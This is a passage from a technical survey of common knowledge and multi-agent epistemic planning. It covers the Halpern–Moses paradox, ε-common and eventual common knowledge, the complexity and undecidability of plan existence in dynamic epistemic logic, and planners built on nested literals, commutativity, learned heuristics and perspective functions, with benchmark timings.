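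If the automatic replies are switched off, the first player sends a single message, which arrives with probability 0.99. When the game is b and the message arrives, the second player is certain of both facts, and the first gives them a probability of 0.99. This event is therefore 0.99-evident, and "this is game b" is common 0.99-belief. It is then an equilibrium for the first player to choose B in game b and for the second to choose B if he gets the message, provided that the loss from choosing B alone is less than 99 times the gain from both choosing it. With automatic replies, the players have many more levels of knowledge, but neither can be confident about how many messages the other received.

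Requiring each chain separately is equivalent to common knowledge, but the corresponding requirement for p-belief is not equivalent to common p-belief. It requires that Ada p-believes the fact, p-believes that Ben p-believes it, and so on, and likewise for Ben. Morris (1999) shows that all of these chains can hold with probability close to 1 while the fact is never common r-belief for any r above one half. This is possible because someone can p-believe two things separately without p-believing both together, as with the lottery tickets in the previous section. The relevant notion depends on the question, and Morris identifies it for equilibrium analysis, best-response dynamics and results about agreement.

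The original agreement result, Aumann's 1976 theorem, concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. If they are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p.

### Uncertain timing

Reliable messengers do not solve the problem either. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, which both know that every message on their link arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends a message at time t without saying when it was sent. At t + ε, R2 can be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot rule out that the message came instantly, so it must wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. Since D2 may have received it as late as t + ε, R2 has to wait until t + 2ε to be sure that D2 knows that R2 knows it arrived.

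Each further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so k layers hold only from t + kε onward. The fact that R2 sent the message never becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues note that this remains true even if ε is a nanosecond. The processors then gain a billion layers every second but never have all of them.

Uncertainty, rather than delay itself, causes this. If every message took exactly ε seconds, the fact would be common knowledge on arrival. If both processors read the same clock and the message stated its sending time t, the fact would be common knowledge at t + ε, even though R2 would not know exactly when the message arrived.

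Halpern and Moses generalise the example into a theorem. Let φ be any fact, and let a member's history be what she started with and everything she has observed so far.

1. If φ is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, by the fixed point axiom. If it is not, nobody can know that it is. So each member's history alone settles whether φ is common knowledge.
2. If some member has the same history in two situations, φ is therefore common knowledge in both or in neither.
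3. Now suppose that timing is slightly uncertain. For any course of events there is another possible one in which D2 has the same experiences at the same times, while everything happens to R2 a tiny amount δ later. D2's history at time t is the same in both, so φ is common knowledge at t in both or in neither. R2's history at t in the second course is the one R2 had at t − δ in the first. So φ is common knowledge at t in the first course exactly if it was common knowledge there at t − δ.
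4. Repeating step 3 leads back to time 0. The steps may become smaller, but they cannot pile up at some moment after 0, because from any such moment another step back is possible.

So φ is common knowledge at time t only if it was common knowledge at the start. Step 3 requires only some uncertainty about when each processor begins and how long messages take. Every practical system has both, unless its processors share a perfect clock. The theorem also applies to people. The muddy children do not all hear and understand their father at the same instant, so strictly speaking they never have common knowledge of what he said.

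This result is known as the Halpern–Moses paradox. Acting together seems to require common knowledge, which the theorem rules out, yet people and computers act together all the time.

### Substitutes for simultaneity

Whether common knowledge arises can depend on how finely the model divides time. If time passes in rounds and everyone hears the father in round 1, his statement becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues argue that such a coarse model is safe to use if the finer model meets the same specification. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process a remark, and that no child hears another's answer before giving her own. Then a child who sees j muddy foreheads can still say no to the first j questions and yes afterwards, and her answers are correct in both models. If the task also required the children to answer at the same instant, the coarse model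 would be misleading.

Halpern and Moses apply a similar test to the agents' own beliefs. Suppose R2 treats the message as common knowledge on sending it, and D2 does so on receiving it. R2 may be wrong for up to ε seconds. But anything either processor could observe also happens in some run where the message arrived instantly and the belief was true, so neither will ever see evidence against it. Halpern and Moses call such beliefs internally knowledge consistent. The beliefs may still do harm while they are false. In a distributed database, for example, sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, and their records disagree in between.

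Halpern and Moses also define weaker states of knowledge that a group can reach. For ε-common knowledge, they replace "everyone knows" with "everyone comes to know at some moment within the same interval of length ε", and again take the greatest fixed point. If a broadcast reaches all processors within ε seconds of one another, then as soon as one processor receives it, the group has ε-common knowledge that it was sent. Agents have this kind of knowledge when they coordinate actions that need only happen close together. If the messenger were sure to arrive within an hour, A could send him and attack immediately, B could attack when he arrived, and the attacks would be at most an hour apart.

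When a group's knowledge is spread over an interval, it can include both a fact and its opposite. For example, if a light goes out during the interval, everyone may know at one moment that it is on and at another that it is off.

Eventual common knowledge, whose fixed point the previous section described, drops the time limit. It suits systems where every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long. Neither notion helps if messages can get lost. In that case, if a plan guarantees that both generals eventually attack whenever one does, neither ever attacks.

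In another variant, a fact is timestamped common knowledge for time T if each agent knows it when her own clock reads T, knows then that all the agents know it when their clocks read T, and so on. If all the clocks agree, this is ordinary common knowledge at T. If they are within ε of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge.

### Knowledge tied to local events

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses replace the clock reading with any local event, meaning one that a player knows is happening whenever it happens, such as sending or receiving a message. They choose one local event for each player and say that everyone knows a fact if each player's event happens at some time in the history and that player knows the fact whenever her event happens. Common knowledge requires this at every level of nesting. For example, when Alice sends a letter, she knows that Bob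 will know the fact when he receives it, and that he will then know that she knew it when she sent the letter, and so on.

The two moments can be far apart. If a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours but always arrives, the contents of its note are common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as it lands. Events co-occur if, in every possible history, either all of them happen or none does. Suppose one of a set of events guarantees a fact. Then that fact is common knowledge whenever any of the events happens, if and only if the events co-occur. Fagin and colleagues had already stated this condition, calling it eventual coordination. The new definition also specifies the moment at which each player has the knowledge, which several classic results require.

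The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who keep telling each other their current probabilities for an event eventually agree. If message delays are uncertain, common knowledge in the old sense never newly arises between them. It does arise in Gonczarowski and Moses's new sense, as long as the messages carry timestamps and there are finitely many initial possibilities. From some reading on each person's clock onward, the contents of all later messages are then common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Aumann's theorem for their definition, so the two people still end up with the same probability.

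They also apply the definition to a family of attack games with deadlines. In one game, the first player must attack by period 49 and the second by period 99, and messages take about 50 periods. The first player learns that conditions are good, sends a message and attacks before it arrives. The second attacks when it arrives, and the attack succeeds. Common knowledge in the old sense never arises in this game. If a failed attack carries an infinite penalty, one strategy gives the best equilibrium in every game of this family, however the players communicate. In this strategy, each player attacks as soon as it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both players' events come before their deadlines.

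Common knowledge in this new sense describes a whole history rather than a group at one instant, and each player takes part in it at her own moment. Suppose Alice writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads her letter on a dry Tuesday. It can then be common knowledge between them that she is certain it is raining "today" and he is certain it is not. For this reason, the new agreement theorem covers only facts that do not change over time, such as how much oil a field contains. The timing theorem also still holds, so generals who had to attack at exactly the same instant would still need common knowledge in the old sense.

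Even under the redefinition, common knowledge does not arise in the electronic mail game, because a message that may get lost breaks co-occurrence. Gonczarowski and Moses consider this correct. The players fail to coordinate, and they think a notion that held anyway would not deserve the name common knowledge. Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern's action-stamped common belief, a related notion from 2023, does hold in that game. It requires only that each agent, if and when she acts, believes the fact and believes that the others meet the same condition. For unreliable messages, Gonczarowski and Moses recommend common p-belief, with each player's belief tied to a local event as in the redefinition.

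## The cost of nested queries over possible worlds

A computer can quickly check nested knowledge and common knowledge in a finite model of worlds and links. But the model may need an enormous number of worlds, and each action can add more. The problem is worst in planning, where a program has to consider many sequences of actions and compute a new model after every step.

### Quick checks on large models

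To check K_a K_b p, a program first marks the worlds where p is true. It then goes through Ben's links once to mark the worlds where K_b p is true, and through Ada's links once to mark the worlds where K_a K_b p is true. Each operator takes one pass over the links, so the total time is at most proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. For C p, the program follows everybody's links outwards from the actual world until it finds no new worlds, and checks that p is true at every world it reached.

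Nesting therefore adds little computation, since ten nested operators need only ten passes over the worlds. Adding facts increases the computation much faster. If a situation involves n yes-or-no facts and nobody knows anything about them, each of the 2^n combinations is a possible world, so ten facts give about a thousand worlds and thirty give about a billion. Ordinary planning has the same problem. Bolander points out that a father with n parcels to collect faces at least 2^n states, although he can fetch the parcels one at a time in n trips. Planning languages avoid writing out the states by describing only the initial situation and each action's conditions and effects. Researchers measure the difficulty of planning against the length of this short description, and by that measure even a single pass over all the worlds can take exponential time.

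For a single agent, the number of worlds need not exceed 2^n, because a program can merge any worlds she considers possible that agree on every fact. With several agents, such worlds may have to stay separate, like the two heads worlds in the earlier coin example. A program may merge two worlds only if they agree on every fact and each agent's links from them lead to worlds that match in the same way. Planners depend on this merging, called bisimulation contraction, in practice, but it does not limit the number of worlds.

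### How an action adds worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic, the framework behind much of epistemic planning, represents an action in much the same way as a situation. Instead of possible worlds, the action has possible events, and links show which events each agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which gives the facts it changes. To find the situation after the action, a program computes the product update:

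- The new worlds are all the pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition is true there.
- An agent has a link between two pairs if she could not tell the old worlds apart and cannot tell the events apart.
- The facts in a new world are those of the old world, with the event's changes.

Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) work this out for the two generals in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*. Let d be "A will attack at dawn". At first there are two worlds, d is true in one and false in the other, and only B cannot tell them apart. A then sends a messenger, who may arrive or be captured. He can arrive with the message only if d is true, but he can be captured in either world. B can tell which happened, but A cannot. Two worlds and two events make four pairs, and the precondition rules out the one where d is false and the messenger arrives, leaving three.

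| New world | Is d true? | Messenger | A cannot rule out | B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | yes | arrived | v1, v2 | v1 |
| v2 | yes | captured | v1, v2 | v2, v3 |
| v3 | no | captured | v3 | v2, v3 |

In the actual world, v1, B knows d. A does not know that B knows d, because A cannot rule out v2, where B cannot rule out v3. If B sends the messenger back, the same calculation gives a chain of four worlds, and a third message makes it five. Only three facts matter (d, whether the messenger is with A, and whether he is with B), but every message adds a world that no program can merge with the others.

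Other actions multiply the worlds. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, describe someone who notices that his car lights are on. He can tell one friend, tell another friend, or turn the lights off, and neither friend always knows which he did. The model starts with three worlds, and the lights are on in one. Each action turns every world with the lights on into three, two of which still have the lights on, while each world with the lights off remains one world. The count goes from 3 to 5 to 9, and it reaches 2,049 after ten actions if the program merges no worlds. Bolander and Andersen point out that the number of worlds has no upper bound even with merging.

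### Satisfiability

Some planners store what agents know as a list of formulas instead of a model, which avoids writing out the worlds. But to find out whether the formulas imply that Ada knows p, the planner must establish that no model makes them true and K_a p false. This requires solving the satisfiability problem, which is deciding whether some model makes a formula true, and that is much harder than checking a formula in a given model.

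In 1992, Halpern and Moses showed that satisfiability without the common knowledge operator is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents whose links mean "cannot tell apart". A program therefore needs only polynomial memory, but every known method can take exponential time. Adding common knowledge makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so any method must take exponential time in the worst case.

Common knowledge makes the problem harder because it lets a short formula impose a rule on every world that a chain of links can reach. Suppose n facts stand for the binary digits of a number. A formula of moderate length can require the number to be zero in the actual world. It can also require common knowledge that, whenever the number is below its maximum, someone considers possible a world where it is one higher. Any model of this formula has at least 2^n worlds.

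*A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that stores formulas in a normal form that speeds up reasoning about nested belief. The planner accepts arbitrary formulas about nested belief, but it allows common knowledge only of factual constraints that never change.

### Deciding whether a plan exists

Given an initial situation, a finite list of actions and a goal formula, the plan existence problem asks whether any sequence of the actions reaches the goal. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

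Bolander and Andersen gave the first proof in 2011. They use epistemic actions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each used cell of the tape is a world, and the links between neighbouring cells belong alternately to two agents. Two agents are necessary because a single agent's links would connect every cell to every other, losing the order of the tape. The world for the cell that the machine is reading also records the machine's internal state. Each action performs one instruction by changing the symbol, moving the state record to a neighbouring world, and adding a world if the machine reaches an unused cell.

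The goal is for some world in the chain to record the halting state, which means that it is not common knowledge that the machine is still running. A plan exists if and only if the machine eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine. Bolander and Andersen also remove the need for common knowledge in the proof by adding a third agent with links between all the worlds of the chain. This agent knows exactly what was common knowledge before.

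A planner can still search all plans of length one, then length two, and so on. It will find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may never stop. In the generals' problem, it takes n messages for everyone to know d to depth n. Exactly one action is available at each step, and it always leads to a new situation, so a search for a plan that achieves common knowledge of d never ends.

Limiting the depth of the actions' preconditions does little to help, as Bolander (2020) explains in *Epistemic Planning* with the generals' chain. Sending a message makes the chain one world longer. Another action, whose preconditions depend only on whether B knows d, can make it one world shorter by deleting the last world and making d false in the one before it. The length of a chain can therefore store a number that actions raise and lower. A machine with two such counters that can test whether they are zero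 can carry out any computation.

There is also a general way around a depth limit. An action can record whether K_b p is true at each world as a new fact. A later action can then test whether Ada knows the new fact, a depth-1 test that amounts to K_a K_b p. Bolander and colleagues use this method to translate planning problems of any depth into ones with preconditions of depth at most 1. Their survey and a later proof give the following results for goals about nested knowledge without the common knowledge operator.

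| Preconditions | Can actions change facts? | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| About facts only | No | PSPACE-complete |
| About facts only | Yes | Decidable |
| Depth 1 | Yes | Undecidable |
| Depth 1 | No | Undecidable (proved in 2026) |

In the second and third rows, the changes depend only on facts. If they may depend on what agents know, the problem is undecidable even when the preconditions depend only on facts. The first row is easier because the order of actions doesn't matter when their preconditions depend only on facts and the facts never change, so a plan only has to specify how many times each action happens. The decidable case in the second row can still require an extreme amount of computation. The best upper bound Bolander reports for it is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 and so on) whose height is one more than the depth of the goal.

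The last row was open until April 2026, when *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled it. The proof uses a puzzle about blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another underneath. No program can decide, for every set of blocks, whether copies of them can be laid in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. In the planning version, the first actions add blocks, which lengthens two paths of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. Later actions remove matching symbols from the ends of the two paths, and the plan succeeds if both paths shrink to nothing. No action changes any fact, and no precondition has a depth greater than 1.

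The result holds for two or more agents, whatever the logic of their knowledge or belief. Planning with public statements alone is still decidable, because such statements can only remove worlds. The answers in the muddy children puzzle are public statements, and they too have depth 1 and change no facts.

A planner can also track nested knowledge only to a fixed depth k, as in a search Bolander describes in later slides. The search is guaranteed to find a plan of at most u actions, if one exists, when k is at least c × u + o, where c is the greatest depth of any precondition and o is the depth of the goal. Each action can use up c levels, because what an agent learns from it depends on knowledge that was c levels deeper beforehand. With preconditions of depth 1, a goal of depth 2 and at most ten actions, k has to be 12. The bound on the running time is then a tower of 13 twos with the number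 of agents or facts on top, whichever is larger. Even checking that a given plan works remains intractable when any four of the five quantities (agents, facts, precondition depth, goal depth and plan length) are fixed.

### Listing nested literals

Another approach takes less computation by allowing only literals. A literal is a fact or its negation, with any number of knowledge operators in front, each of which may be negated. "Ada knows that Ben does not know p" is a literal, but "Ada knows p or q" is not. A proper epistemic knowledge base is a set of such literals. Starting in 2015, Christian Muise and colleagues built planners that list every literal up to a fixed nesting depth, treat each one as an ordinary yes-or-no variable, and pass the result to standard planning software, which needs no worlds or links.

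The size of the list is easy to work out. With n facts there are 2n literals of depth 0. To make a literal one level deeper, we put either "i knows" or "i does not know" in front of it, and with m agents there are 2m ways to do this. So there are 2n × (2m)^k literals of depth k, and the whole list up to depth d has

2n × (1 + 2m + (2m)^2 + … + (2m)^d)

literals. For ten facts, this gives:

| Agents | Up to depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
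|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 420 | 1,700 | 6,820 |
| 3 | 140 | 860 | 5,180 | 31,100 |
| 5 | 220 | 2,220 | 22,220 | 222,220 |
| 10 | 420 | 8,420 | 168,420 | 3,368,420 |

Some of these literals are redundant. "Ada knows that she knows p" means the same as "Ada knows p", so each level after the first has only 2(m − 1) choices. This reduction makes a large difference for two agents but very little for ten.

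The number of literals grows linearly with the number of facts. With a hundred facts and three agents, a list up to depth 3 has 51,800 literals, whereas a model might need 2^100 worlds, or about 10^30. But the list grows exponentially with depth, while a model stays the same size however deep the query is. The muddy children puzzle with twenty muddy children needs twenty nested levels of knowledge that someone is muddy, which takes more than 10^32 literals even if this is the only fact on the list.

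The list also omits some knowledge, most obviously that one of several things is true. Huang and colleagues mention this limitation in planners that translate problems for standard planning software, along with restrictions to public actions and to plans that cannot branch on what an agent observes.

No list of fixed depth can capture common knowledge either, because a literal of depth k depends only on worlds at most k links away. Once the generals have exchanged more messages than the list's maximum depth, A will attack at dawn in all of those worlds, so every literal on the list about the attack has the same value as if they had agreed on it in person. A planner could add "it is common knowledge that p" to the list as a separate variable, but would then need separate rules for how each action changes it.

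### When the order of the agents makes no difference

Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, allow formulas and preconditions of any depth, and restrict the models instead. They add one axiom, called commutativity, to the usual logic of knowledge:

K_i K_j φ implies K_j K_i φ.

The condition is that whenever Ada knows that Ben knows something, Ben also knows that Ada knows it. Equivalently, any world reachable by following Ada's links and then Ben's is also reachable by following Ben's and then Ada's. The box with a penny and a quarter meets this condition because Alice's links connect worlds that differ at most in the quarter, and Bob's connect worlds that differ at most in the penny, so the order doesn't matter.

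Under this axiom, common knowledge reduces to a single formula. For a group of two or more agents, numbered 1 to m, Burigana and colleagues prove that

C φ is equivalent to K_1 K_2 … K_m φ.

To show that a group has common knowledge of φ, it is enough to check one string of knowledge operators that names each member once, in any order. Suppose that K_a K_b K_c φ is true for Ada, Ben and Cat. Any other string of their operators then follows, for example K_b K_a K_b φ. What Cat knows is true, so we can drop her operator to get K_a K_b φ. Ben knows that he knows whatever he knows, so we can repeat his operator to get K_a K_b K_b φ. The axiom then lets us swap the first two operators to get K_b K_a K_b φ. The same steps produce every string, and common knowledge is the conjunction of all of them, so φ is common knowledge among the three.

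It follows that if a chain of links of any length leads from one world to another, so does a chain with at most one link per agent. The number of worlds after merging therefore has an upper limit that depends only on the number of agents and facts. This leaves finitely many possible situations, so a planner can search them all and stop, which makes plan existence decidable. The paper leaves open how long the search takes.

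However, the axiom rules out many ordinary situations. It fails when Ada has peeked at the coin while Ben was away, and when the first message between the generals arrives, because in both cases only one of the two people knows that the other knows the fact. Burigana and colleagues' planner rejects any plan that passes through a situation that violates the axiom, so it forbids the first message and immediately reports that the generals cannot reach common knowledge. That answer is right, but the planner would also report that B cannot learn of the attack, even though a single message would be enough.

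They defend the axiom as suitable for agents who cooperate and can observe one another's actions. But even a fully public announcement can make the axiom fail. Suppose there are only two children, Ann and Bob, only Ann is muddy, and their father announces that at least one of them is. Ann sees that Bob is clean, so she knows that she is muddy, and she knows that Bob can see it. But as far as Bob knows, he could be muddy too, in which case Ann could not tell that she is. So Ann knows that Bob knows she is muddy, but Bob does not know that Ann knows it, which violates the axiom.

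Burigana and colleagues also study weaker versions. One requires only that (K_i K_j)^b φ implies (K_j K_i)^b φ, where b is the number of times each pair is repeated. With b greater than 1, planning remains decidable for two agents but becomes undecidable for three or more. A larger b lets the generals exchange a few more messages before the planner stops searching. In another version, the order of the knowledge operators makes no difference only in strings that name a fixed number of different agents, and planning is decidable for groups of any size.

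### Learned guidance for the search

Other researchers keep the full possible-worlds models and try to examine fewer of them. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to estimate how many actions separate a given possible-worlds model from the goal. The training examples come from partial searches of smaller problems. The planner works backwards from each goal it finds and labels the models along the way with their distance from it. On a new problem, the planner first explores the models with the lowest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining.

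On 66 test problems, the planner with learned guidance explored an average of 64 models, against 242 for a breadth-first search, which tries all the shorter plans before any longer one. These averages cover the middle half of the problems that both methods solved. But the learned version solved 59 problems within ten minutes and the breadth-first search solved 61, and they took about the same time, 1.0 and 0.9 seconds. Estimating the distance to the goal takes time for each model, and the program handles models one at a time when it could process them in batches. The number of models fell from 610 to 65 in a family of problems about collaboration and communication, but just from 14 to 10 in a family where the problems differed only in how deeply the goal was nested.

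Briglia and colleagues trained one network on two families of problems and tested it more widely. Search guided by the network explored 288 models, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, but took about three times as long. It solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best of four hand-designed guides solved 62. The network reduces how many models the planner explores, but the planner still has to build each one and check the goal in it.

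## Perspective functions and nested queries

The planners described so far keep an explicit record of what the agents know, either as possible worlds or as a list of formulas, and both can grow very large. But in many problems, an agent's knowledge follows from what it can see, and an ordinary description of the situation determines who can see what. A planner can then store only that description and work out the agents' knowledge when needed.

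Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2022) built a planner on this principle in *Planning with Perspectives*. Each agent i has a perspective function f_i that takes a state and returns the part agent i sees.

### Knowing by seeing

*Multiagent epistemic planning* (Herzig 2019) traces the idea to 2005 work by Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge. In their models, each agent observes a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, and two worlds look alike to the agent if they agree on those facts. Herzig calls the approach "anti-Hintikka" because it starts from the origins of knowledge, observation and communication. Its drawback is that who observes what is always common knowledge. If Ada observes the coin, Ben knows that she does, so the model cannot describe her peeking while he is out of the room.

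Olivier Gasquet, Valentin Goranko and François Schwarzentruber introduced Big Brother Logic in 2014. Its agents are cameras in a plane, each with a position, a direction and an angle of view. A camera sees whatever lies within its angle of view, and cameras never block one another's sight. Camera a knows that camera b sees c exactly when a sees both b and c, and b sees c.

Martin Cooper, Herzig and colleagues dropped the geometry in 2016 and let agents "see" any fact, for example by hearing it over the telephone. They write S_i p for "agent i sees whether p is true". Early drafts called this "knowing whether", according to Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019), in *What you get is what you see*, the first version of the perspective model. An agent knows p when p is true and the agent sees whether p is true:

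K_i p is equivalent to p ∧ S_i p.

Seeing can be nested too. S_a S_b p means that Ada sees whether Ben sees p, and Herzig derives nested knowledge from it:

K_a K_b p is equivalent to p ∧ S_a p ∧ S_b p ∧ S_a S_b p.

All four conditions hold in the earlier example where Ada peeked at the coin while Ben was away, but S_b S_a p is false because Ben cannot tell whether she peeked.

A planner that works this way has to store S_a S_b p, S_b S_a p and all deeper combinations as separate facts, and update them after every action. The number of facts multiplies with each level of nesting, as it does in lists of nested literals. Perspective functions let the planner compute these facts from the state instead of storing them.

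### Three conditions

A state assigns values to variables, such as "coin = heads". Values can be numbers, and agents have their own variables, such as their locations. A partial state leaves some variables out. Agent i's perspective function f_i maps a state s to a partial state f_i(s), which contains the variables the agent sees. The agent sees whether a statement is true if f_i(s) is enough to determine whether it is true. As in Cooper and colleagues' logic, the agent knows a statement if it is true and the agent sees whether it is true.

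Hu and colleagues let the modeller choose the perspective functions, provided that they meet three conditions for all states s and s′:

- f_i(s) ⊆ s, so an agent's perspective is always part of the state.
- f_i(f_i(s)) = f_i(s), so applying the function a second time changes nothing.
- If s ⊆ s′, then f_i(s) ⊆ f_i(s′), which makes the function monotone.

Because a perspective is part of the state, it can omit variables but never change their values. Whatever an agent sees or knows is therefore true, so the model cannot represent false beliefs.

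Because of the condition on repeated application, agents who know something also know that they know it. If Ada sees the coin, the coin is still there when the planner applies her function to her own perspective, so she also sees that she sees it. Hu (2025), in the thesis *Seen Is Believing*, also derives the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not. But the derivation relies on an extra rule, that agents always see whether they see something, which the three conditions do not guarantee. Suppose that someone can see a lamp only when it is lit. When it is unlit, her perspective is empty, so for all she can see, the lamp might be lit, and then she would know that it was. She therefore does not know that the lamp is lit, and does not know that she lacks this knowledge. This is the same one-way situation that led Hintikka to reject the principle.

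Monotonicity means that adding to a state never removes anything from an agent's perspective. Since f_a(s) is part of s, f_b(f_a(s)) is part of f_b(s), so Ada's picture of what Ben sees never contains anything he does not see. The same argument applies to every complete state that agrees with what Ada sees, and these are the states she cannot rule out. So if the coin is in f_b(f_a(s)), Ben sees it in all of them.

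### One function call per level

Ben sits at a table with a coin in front of him. Ada has slipped into the room and stands behind him, where she can see Ben, the coin and a playing card pinned to the back wall. The state has four variables: a (Ada is in the room), b (Ben is at the table), coin (the coin shows heads) and card (the card is an ace).

Ada sees everything in the state if she is in the room, and only her own variable if she is outside. Ben sees b and the coin. If an agent's own variable is missing from a partial state, that agent's perspective of it is empty, because we can't determine what Ada sees, for example, without knowing where she is. Each agent's perspective must therefore include the agent's own variable. Otherwise, applying the function a second time would return nothing, which would break the condition on repeated application.

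| Perspective | Variables it contains |
|---|---|
| f_a(s), what Ada sees | a, b, coin, card |
| f_b(s), what Ben sees | b, coin |
| f_b(f_a(s)), what Ada sees of Ben's view | b, coin |
| f_a(f_b(s)), what Ben sees of Ada's view | none |

To check whether Ada knows that Ben knows the coin shows heads, the planner first computes the part of the state that Ada sees, f_a(s). It then treats that part as the whole state and computes what Ben sees in it, f_b(f_a(s)). The result contains the coin with the value heads, so the answer is yes. The planner applies the function for the outermost knowledge operator first, so f_a is on the inside of the formula.

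Ben does not know whether Ada sees the coin. His perspective contains nothing about her, so f_a(f_b(s)) is empty. As far as he can see, she might be outside, where she could not see it. Ada also knows that Ben does not know which card is on the wall, because she sees both him and the card, and the card is missing from f_b(f_a(s)).

Each further level of nesting takes one more function call. To evaluate "Ada knows that Ben knows that Ada knows the coin shows heads", the planner applies f_a to f_b(f_a(s)). Because f_b(f_a(s)) lacks Ada's variable, the result is empty and the statement is false. Applying more functions to an empty perspective leaves it empty.

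A query with k nested operators therefore needs k calls, and the partial state never grows from one call to the next. With simple functions like these, ten nested operators over thirty variables take ten passes over at most thirty values. If the variables are yes-or-no facts, each pass over a model of possible worlds could cover a billion worlds. The planner never has to write out the complete states, because one partial state stands for all those that agree with it.

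Nested calls find only the facts that Ada knows Ben knows, and she has to see those facts herself. Suppose Ben takes the card and holds it so that only he can see its face. Ada knows that he knows which card it is. But the card's value is missing from f_a(s), so it is missing from f_b(f_a(s)) too. To answer this kind of question correctly, a planner has to try out the values that the card might have.

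### Writing a perspective function

Each new kind of problem needs its own perspective functions, which Hu and colleagues write in C++. The planner calls these functions without any information about how they work, and handles only ordinary variables and actions itself. It checks the knowledge goals each time the search generates a new state, so it computes only the knowledge that a goal or action mentions.

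For Big Brother Logic, the function says that a camera sees an object if the angle between the direction the camera faces and the line from the camera to the object is at most half the camera's angle of view. This short formula covers every possible position and direction, which a list of yes-or-no facts could not do. But the planning software in the experiments accepted only discrete variables, so the cameras moved and turned in whole steps.

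In one of these problems, two cameras face each other and an object lies behind the second one. Only the first camera can move. The goal is for the first camera to see the object without the second being able to tell. In 0.6 seconds, the planner found a six-move plan in which the first camera leaves the second one's field of view while keeping the object in its own.

An example in Hu's thesis shows why obstacles need more care. Two cameras can see each other, and both can see a ball, but a wall hides from the first camera part of the line between the second camera and the ball. Hu's function leaves the ball out of what the first camera sees the second camera seeing, because the first camera cannot check that the line is clear. If the function assumed a clear line whenever the state did not mention a wall, adding a wall to the state would make an agent see less, which would violate monotonicity.

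Perspective functions can also describe seeing in a looser sense. Hu and colleagues model a social network in which people can read the posts and friend lists on their friends' pages. Ann is friends with Bob, Cat and Dan; Eve is friends with Bob and Dan; and Cat is friends with Dan. If someone posts a message on Bob's page, both Ann and Eve can read it. But they are not friends, so Ann's perspective contains nothing about Eve, and Eve's perspective within Ann's is empty. Both know the message, but neither knows that the other does.

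The planner can exploit such gaps. One task is to post a secret in three parts so that only Ann learns all of it. The planner puts one part each on Ann's, Bob's and Cat's pages. Bob cannot read Cat's page, Cat and Dan cannot read Bob's, and Eve can read only Bob's of the three. Another task is to tell everyone except Ann about a surprise party. The planner searched all the possibilities and found no plan, because Ann can read every page that Cat can. When Hu and colleagues made Cat and Eve friends, the planner posted everything on Eve's page.

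One might object that writing such functions requires a good understanding of how knowledge changes. Hu and colleagues reply that the modeller has to describe these changes in any planner, either in the effects of each action or by accepting the assumptions built into a planning language. Their reply is fair, but the modeller must still check that the functions are correct and meet the three conditions.

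The functions also work best when the current state determines who knows what. In the gossip problem, several friends each have a secret, and whenever two of them talk by phone they exchange everything they know. What Ada learns from a call with Ben depends on what Ben had already heard, so the state must include some record of the past. Hu and colleagues first stored one bit for every nested literal, and with three friends the planner ran out of memory at depth 3. They then stored only the sequence of calls and had the function recompute the knowledge that appears in the goal.

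They compared this version with a specialized program that Cooper and colleagues wrote for gossip problems. With five friends and a single goal of depth 5, the perspective planner took 8 seconds and the specialized program took 451. But when the goals covered all the nested knowledge at that depth, the perspective planner took 559 seconds and the specialized program took 60, since recomputing only the knowledge needed for the goals saves little when they cover nearly all of it.

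### Corridor and Grapevine

The main experiments compared the perspective planner with the literal-based planner of Muise and colleagues on two standard test problems. In Corridor, agents move along a row of rooms, and when one announces a secret, everyone in the same room or an adjacent one hears it. In Grapevine, there are only two rooms, each agent has its own secret, and only agents in the same room hear a secret when it is shared. In both problems, some agents must learn a secret and others must not, and the goals can include nested knowledge.

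| Problem | Agents | Goals | Depth | Perspective planner | Literal-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.18 s |
| Corridor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.004 s | 0.69 s |
| Corridor | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.003 s | 29.5 s |
| Corridor | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.009 s | 15.7 s |
| Grapevine | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.05 s | 0.46 s |
| Grapevine | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.14 s | 30.7 s |
| Grapevine | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.17 s | 3.8 s |
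| Grapevine | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 s | 228 s |
| Grapevine | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.47 s | no result in 10 minutes |

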